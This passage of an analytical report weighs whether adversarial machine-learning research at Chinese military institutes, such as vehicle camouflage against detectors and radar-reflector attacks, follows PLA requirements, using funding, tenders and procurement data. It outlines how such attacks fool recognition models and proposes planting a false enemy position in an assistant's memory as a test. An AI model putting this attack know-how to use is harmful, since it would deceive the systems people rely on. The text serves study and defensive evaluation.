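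*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, covers both the exact and the approximate methods. Several tools cited in *SoK* (2020), a survey of robustness proofs, combine the two. They first calculate ranges that take little computation, then split an uncertain ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases and recalculate each. They repeat this until they find a proof or run out of time. If a tool runs out of time, it has not determined whether the model is safe.

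A military user also has to check the range of changes a proof covers. A proof for changes of up to 16 out of 255 in each pixel's value around one radar image of a tank does not cover a new viewing angle, which can change many pixels by much more. Because the proof applies only to that image, the next image from the battlefield would need another one. The proof also does not show that the model labeled the original image correctly, since a model can give the same wrong label across the whole range.

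Verification tools are still improving. Their developers compare them in an annual contest, and its latest report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), cites research on networks for traffic signs, video and computer systems. It also cites work by Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui on detecting "unsound" verifiers. These can certify something false, so a military that relies on a proof has to check the program that produced it.

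For language models, even stating the property to be verified is difficult. Changing every pixel slightly leaves a picture looking the same, but deleting "not" from a reconnaissance report reverses its meaning, so a model should sometimes change its answer after a tiny change in the text. Testers will probably have to rely on trials to check assistants such as NUDT's for a long time. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems in Military Command and Control* (2026) covers software that carries out tasks in several steps. It lists robustness to degraded or hostile inputs separately from security, which includes attacks on the software's tools and memory. A tester could plant one false enemy position in a battalion assistant's memory and count how many later recommendations depend on that position.

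## How to judge whether the research follows military requirements

Car camouflage, robust radar recognition, network defense and tests of intelligent weapons would be useful to an army, but that does not show that the army asked anyone to study them. Military needs may set the topics at NUDT and AMS, or researchers there may simply follow the international machine-learning literature. The same work may also serve both attack and defense, in which case nobody can tell its purpose from the paper.

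### The case for each reading

The chain of command is the first argument that the research follows military needs. Xi wanted "combat-oriented" research from AMS, and NUDT dropped disciplines partly because of their weak ties to military technology. A researcher who wanted to spend years on a civilian topic such as shopping recommendations would presumably struggle to get approval at either place. The topics also fit, since recognition models work near the start of a kill chain, and NUDT's radar researchers wrote openly about drones, satellites and electronic warfare. Even the toy cars in *FCA* fit, because a military institute can publish the harmless version of a project and keep the tests on missile launchers secret.

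The argument about secrecy is hard to test, because if papers about tanks and toy cars both count as evidence of military demand, no paper could count against it.

*FCA* is also the best example of researchers following the literature. Wang and colleagues introduced adversarial attacks as a security issue that interests academics and industry, and they chose a car because vehicle surveillance is common in daily life. They took their images and toy-car procedure from the DAS team, and their smoothness term from research on fooling face recognition. They compared their pattern with other published attacks, but not with a camouflage net or standard military paint, as an army would want. Publications count at NUDT, so a young researcher there has good reason to choose a subject that conference reviewers like, whatever the PLA needs.

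Both readings can be true of one paper, since a student might pick a fashionable topic and a supervisor might approve it because it could be useful to the military.

The dual-use reading mostly concerns how people use the research, so it is compatible with either account of where the topic came from. Its best support is adversarial training, in which the developer must attack a model to defend it. Peng and colleagues used the same search for radar reflectors to fool eight networks and to train a more resistant one. An army could use the search program to hide its own tanks or to find an enemy's. An order for better defenses could even produce a paper that contains only attacks.

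Publishing a vehicle pattern is some evidence that the military does not plan to use it. Wang and colleagues promised to release their code, and Suryanto and colleagues later tested the published texture. An army that painted its vehicles with that pattern would already have given the enemy examples to train on. It could still use the method to design a new pattern in secret.

### Four checks

There does not seem to be an established method for telling these readings apart. The four checks below are a proposal, and a reader can apply them to most papers in a few minutes:

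1. Who paid for the work? A grant from a military body is good evidence that the military wanted it. A civilian grant is only weak evidence of the opposite.
2. Are the object and the sensor military? A missile launcher on radar suggests a military need more than a family car in front of an ordinary camera does.
3. Do the tests reproduce battlefield conditions? These include realistic distances, bad weather, full-size equipment and an opponent who adapts.
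4. Did the topic come before or after its civilian counterpart? A group that starts on a problem before civilians do probably has some other source of demand. A late start proves less, because armies often adapt civilian techniques.

A result is only informative if it is more common under one reading than under another. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80 percent of the open papers written to meet a military need list only civilian grants, and that 95 percent of the papers that follow the literature do. A reader who began at even odds and found only civilian grants should lower the probability of a military need from 50 percent to

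0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.95) = 46 percent

If half of the papers were driven by a military need, and 10 percent of those acknowledged a military project, compared with 1 percent of the others, finding such an acknowledgment would raise from 50 to 91 percent the probability that a paper was driven by a military need. The true percentages are unknown, but military funding is probably much more informative than civilian funding.

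The table applies the checks to one work on each technical subject, with network defense and language models in separate rows:

| Work | Who paid | Object and sensor | Test conditions | Before or after similar work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, car camouflage (AMS) | National science foundation; Hunan postgraduate grant | Civilian car, ordinary camera | Simulator and toy car | After CAMOU and DAS |
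| Peng and colleagues, radar reflectors (NUDT, 2022) | National research program; national science foundation; Changsha talent program | Mostly military vehicles, radar | Simulation on a public dataset | After attacks on photographs, which they adapted to radar |
| Yu and colleagues, survey of network defense (NUDT and Shenzhen University) | National science foundation; Hunan and Changsha talent programs | Spam, malware and network traffic | None, since it is a review | After; it covers work back to 2004 |
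| ChatBIT (AMS and civilian universities) | Beijing city science foundation | Military questions, text | Overlap with reference answers, no opponent | After; it builds on Meta's LLaMA-13B |
| Vulnerability score (AMS, 2025) | No funder identified | Intelligent weapons, no particular sensor | Scores on 14 indicators, not a field trial | Unclear |

None of the identified funders is military, and none of the tests comes close to battlefield conditions. The viewpoint test in *FCA*, for example, uses camera distances of up to 20. The paper gives no unit, but if the distances are in meters, a reconnaissance drone would normally be much farther away.

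The car camouflage paper and the network survey look most like ordinary academic work. Funding sources can be misleading, because a civilian city foundation paid for ChatBIT, a model whose declared purpose was military. Of the five, the vulnerability score is the most likely to meet a military need, since few civilians have to grade intelligent weapons.

The radar paper is the hardest to judge. Its use of tank images is weaker evidence of a military requirement than it appears, because MSTAR is the usual public dataset and researchers at Fudan, a civilian university, attacked the same images. The switch from pixels to reflectors is more informative, because it would help a soldier who needs to hide a vehicle but can't access the enemy's image files. But academics often criticize attacks for being physically impossible, so the researchers could have chosen the same design simply to publish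 a better paper.

### The checks applied to South Korean camouflage

*ACTIVE* is a good test of the checks because South Korea's Agency for Defense Development is known to have helped fund it. Apart from the funding and two authors' affiliations, the paper looks civilian. Suryanto and colleagues used a simulator and model cars, and built on several earlier attacks. Their short discussion of the social implications warned about self-driving cars and did not mention armies.

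Suryanto and colleagues extracted the most common colors from the background images and rewarded patterns that used them, much as conventional camouflage does. This is the one hint of military requirements in the design, and it is easy to miss because they also presented the step as a way to make the pattern look more natural.

Without the byline and acknowledgments, a reader would probably have taken *ACTIVE* for ordinary computer vision research. The civilian cars in *FCA* are therefore weak evidence that AMS had no military use in mind. *ACTIVE* does not show that *FCA* had a hidden sponsor either, since academics with no military connection would also use a simulator and model cars.

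### Why the topic alone proves little

One way to test whether a topic is military is to see whether civilians study it too, but for vehicle camouflage it is hard to find research to compare against that has no link to defense. *ACTIVE* received defense funding. Zhou and colleagues, who also retested *FCA*, work at a campus of the Harbin Institute of Technology. That university is one of China's "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group with deep ties to the PLA and the defense industry, according to McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. *CAMOU* should not count as civilian until someone has checked its authors' employers.

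The 2025 camouflage paper by Liu and colleagues, from three civilian universities, is a better comparison, but McFaul and colleagues found that one of them, Tsinghua, had won seven AI-related contracts from the Chinese military in two years. Radar research offers cleaner comparisons, because university researchers in Shanghai and Adelaide have published attacks on the same kind of recognition model that NUDT researchers have attacked.

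The number of defense links suggests that several militaries consider vehicle camouflage worth studying, but it does not explain why a particular researcher chose the topic. Either an AMS engineer with orders to hide launchers or a doctoral student looking for a publishable improvement on DAS could have written *FCA*, so better evidence of motive has to come from outside the paper.

### What the PLA bought in 2023 and 2024

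CSET has published two studies of PLA procurement that use documents from January 2023 to December 2024. The study by McFaul and colleagues covers 2,857 award notices for AI-related contracts. The prices listed in 2,090 of those notices total $535.5 million. Research institutions won 423 contracts, worth an average of about $161,000 where the price was known.

The number of notices rose 20 percent, from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues incorrectly give the increase as 16 percent. Comparisons with early 2023 are unreliable because a set of contracts from January to April is missing.

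Four of the contracts they name may have something to do with testing, controlling or deceiving AI:

| Winner | Subject of the contract | Possible connection |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | "AI adversarial" virtual targets for drones | Could stress-test a drone's targeting system |
| Beijing Jiaotong University | Uncertainty analysis and a verification environment for deep reinforcement learning | Could show when a decision-making model is unreliable |
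| Rainbow UAV Technology | Indicators and a model for verifying the performance of a drone's sensors | Tests perception, perhaps without an opponent |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | "Bidirectional control" of a neural network that makes decisions | Could help people control the network, but the title is vague |

The Tsinghua contract is the closest to research on adversarial examples, but the translation may make it look closer than it is. The Chinese title uses the ambiguous word 对抗, which here may just mean a contest between opponents. It also has "XX" in place of a withheld part of the name. The software might create targets that fool a recognition model, or it might create simulated enemies for training drones. CSET's suggestion that the software could stress-test targeting is reasonable, but the title doesn't confirm it.

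McFaul and colleagues do not say which unit bought any of the four, so none of them is evidence of a requirement from NUDT or AMS. Their search was also not designed to find documents about AI security. The search terms in their appendix include "adversarial training", "malicious sample" and "explainability", but not the usual Chinese terms for "robustness" (鲁棒性) and "adversarial example" (对抗样本). They probably missed few documents as a result, because the list also includes very general terms such as "algorithm" and "target recognition".

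### What the PLA asked for

Requests for proposals are better evidence of demand than award notices because they describe what the buyer wants. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 of them and read a large subset, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. Several of the requests they describe involve deception:

- recognizing camouflaged personnel and seeing through the camouflage
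- detecting faked images and videos, with four detection models and three benchmark datasets
- creating fakes, with a searchable library of samples and text in at least ten languages
- recognizing faces with "anti-spoofing features", or checking that the camera is looking at a live person
- luring intruders on a network into decoy systems called honeypots, and tracing where they came from
- helping missiles distinguish targets from background clutter.

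The request about camouflaged personnel best matches the camouflage research, but it is for detecting camouflage rather than designing it. Detection requires pictures of good camouflage, so a group that designs patterns could help with that too. The anti-spoofing request comes closest to a defense against a physical attack, because someone might hold up a printed photograph to get past the camera. But resisting a photograph is much easier than resisting a pattern optimized against the model, and the description does not specify which the buyer meant.

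Probasco and colleagues describe no request to make a recognition model robust against adversarial examples, or to test the PLA's own models by attacking them. They mention AI tools for finding "cyber backdoors", but these tools look for weaknesses in networks and are not clearly about backdoors in AI models. A military can make such requests publicly. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance* (2026) reports that the US Army sought industry's help in protecting AI from data poisoning, manipulated inputs and other specialized attacks.

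The contrast is suggestive, but the PLA may have made similar requests that the CSET team had no reason to mention. The team did not count requests by technique and largely excluded those on robotics and autonomous vehicles, where some demand for robustness is likely. It also searched only unclassified documents, and a request for help with the weaknesses of a weapon already in service could well be classified.

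Requests from 2023 and 2024 cannot have prompted *FCA*, which dates from 2021, or NUDT's reflector paper and network survey, which date from 2022. The requests could show that military demand persisted or arrived later, but documents from about 2018 to 2021 would be needed to show that it came before the research.

Many of the requests also gave suppliers only three to six months. A company can adapt an existing product in that time, but research that takes a doctoral student several years probably depends on other channels, such as long-term research programs. So a lack of tenders for robustness would be weak evidence that nobody in the PLA wanted research on it.

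### Tenders from NUDT

NUDT publishes some tenders on its own website, so the buyer is clear. One from November 2024 shows what an explicit operational requirement looks like. The university wanted one unmanned vehicle, built on a six-wheeled military truck, to counter small drones such as the DJI Phantom 4. The vehicle had to detect a drone by radar within 4 kilometers, lock on to it with optical equipment within 3, and carry a microwave device that could deal with it from at least 1.5 kilometers away. The tender specifies the threat, an example target and the distances, none of which appear in *FCA*. But NUDT wanted the vehicle for research and teaching, so even this tender is not an order from a combat unit.

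A tender from April 2026 is closer to the work on recognition. NUDT wanted 30 sequences of matched infrared and visible images of small flying targets, filmed in at least ten settings. The targets had to be about 9 by 9 pixels in the infrared images, and the supplier had to label their outlines and categories. This is a direct response to the data shortage that Chinese military authors complain about. The tender gives a crop-spraying drone as an example of a target. That looks civilian, but a model that finds tiny drones at long range would be useful to an air defense unit. The requirements cover different scenes, but not attempts to hide the targets.

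The most relevant tender for testing, from July 2026, was for a cyber security evaluation of an unnamed imaging and detection system. NUDT wanted a contractor to review the code, scan for vulnerabilities, simulate attacks and repeat the tests after the faults were fixed. The contractor also had to help prepare for the review that approves the final design, so the system may be close to use. All the listed tasks concern the software, network and hardware, so a system could pass them all and still mistake a painted launcher for a bus. NUDT may test recognition separately, or the system may not use AI.

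The project numbers of the two 2026 tenders share the letters "DZKX", which could stand for 电子科学 ("electronic science"). If so, the buyer may be the College of Electronic Science, where most of the reflector paper's authors worked. Someone could check this lead by collecting other tenders with the same letters and comparing their contact names with the author names on papers.

Official statements of what NUDT and AMS are supposed to do are too general to explain a choice of topic. Xi's instructions to the two institutions, for example, are broad enough to cover both adversarial attacks and rocket fuel. To help show whether the research follows military requirements, a statement would have to predate the papers and mention attacks on AI, or robustness.

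### Evidence that would separate the readings

A dated requirement that matches a later paper would be the best evidence that military needs set the paper's topic. For *FCA*, this might be a call from 2019 or 2020 for ways to hide vehicles from object detectors, and a record that the AMS group took on the project. A mention of the project in a student's thesis or a researcher's official biography would also help, since these can include details that a conference paper leaves out.

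A tender that cites a published method would be almost as useful. NUDT's cyber security tender gives the numbers of two test standards, so its buyers do sometimes name the exact documents they want a contractor to follow. If a PLA unit asked for a texture made with the *FCA* method, that would show that the military wanted to use the research, but not that it had asked for the research to be done, because an officer might have read the paper after it was published.

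Such a tender could also show whether the immediate purpose was attack or defense. A buyer who wants printed covers for a particular truck is trying to hide it, while a buyer who wants a detector that still finds the truck under those covers is trying to defeat camouflage. A buyer who wants both may be setting up a test range, in which case the dual-use reading would be correct.

The AMS group may instead be following the academic literature if it takes up each new type of attack about a year after the attack appears at a major conference, and drops it when reviewers lose interest. A researcher could check this by listing the group's papers by date and finding the earliest similar paper for each. The move to thermal cameras would be a good first case, because soldiers have an obvious reason to hide from them, but other researchers may have published the idea first.

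Comparing NUDT with a civilian university would also help, provided that both have large radar departments. If, for example, 60 percent of NUDT's papers on adversarial attacks used radar or thermal images, compared with 20 percent at the civilian university, that would suggest that something besides the general literature was influencing NUDT's choices. If the civilian university had a much smaller radar department, the same gap might only reflect NUDT's larger number of radar engineers.

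Anyone who plans to use tenders should save them when they are published, along with the date and the buyer's name. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, and their paper doesn't cite individual documents, partly because the documents are sensitive, so another researcher cannot easily search the same 9,000 requests for "robustness" and see who asked for it.
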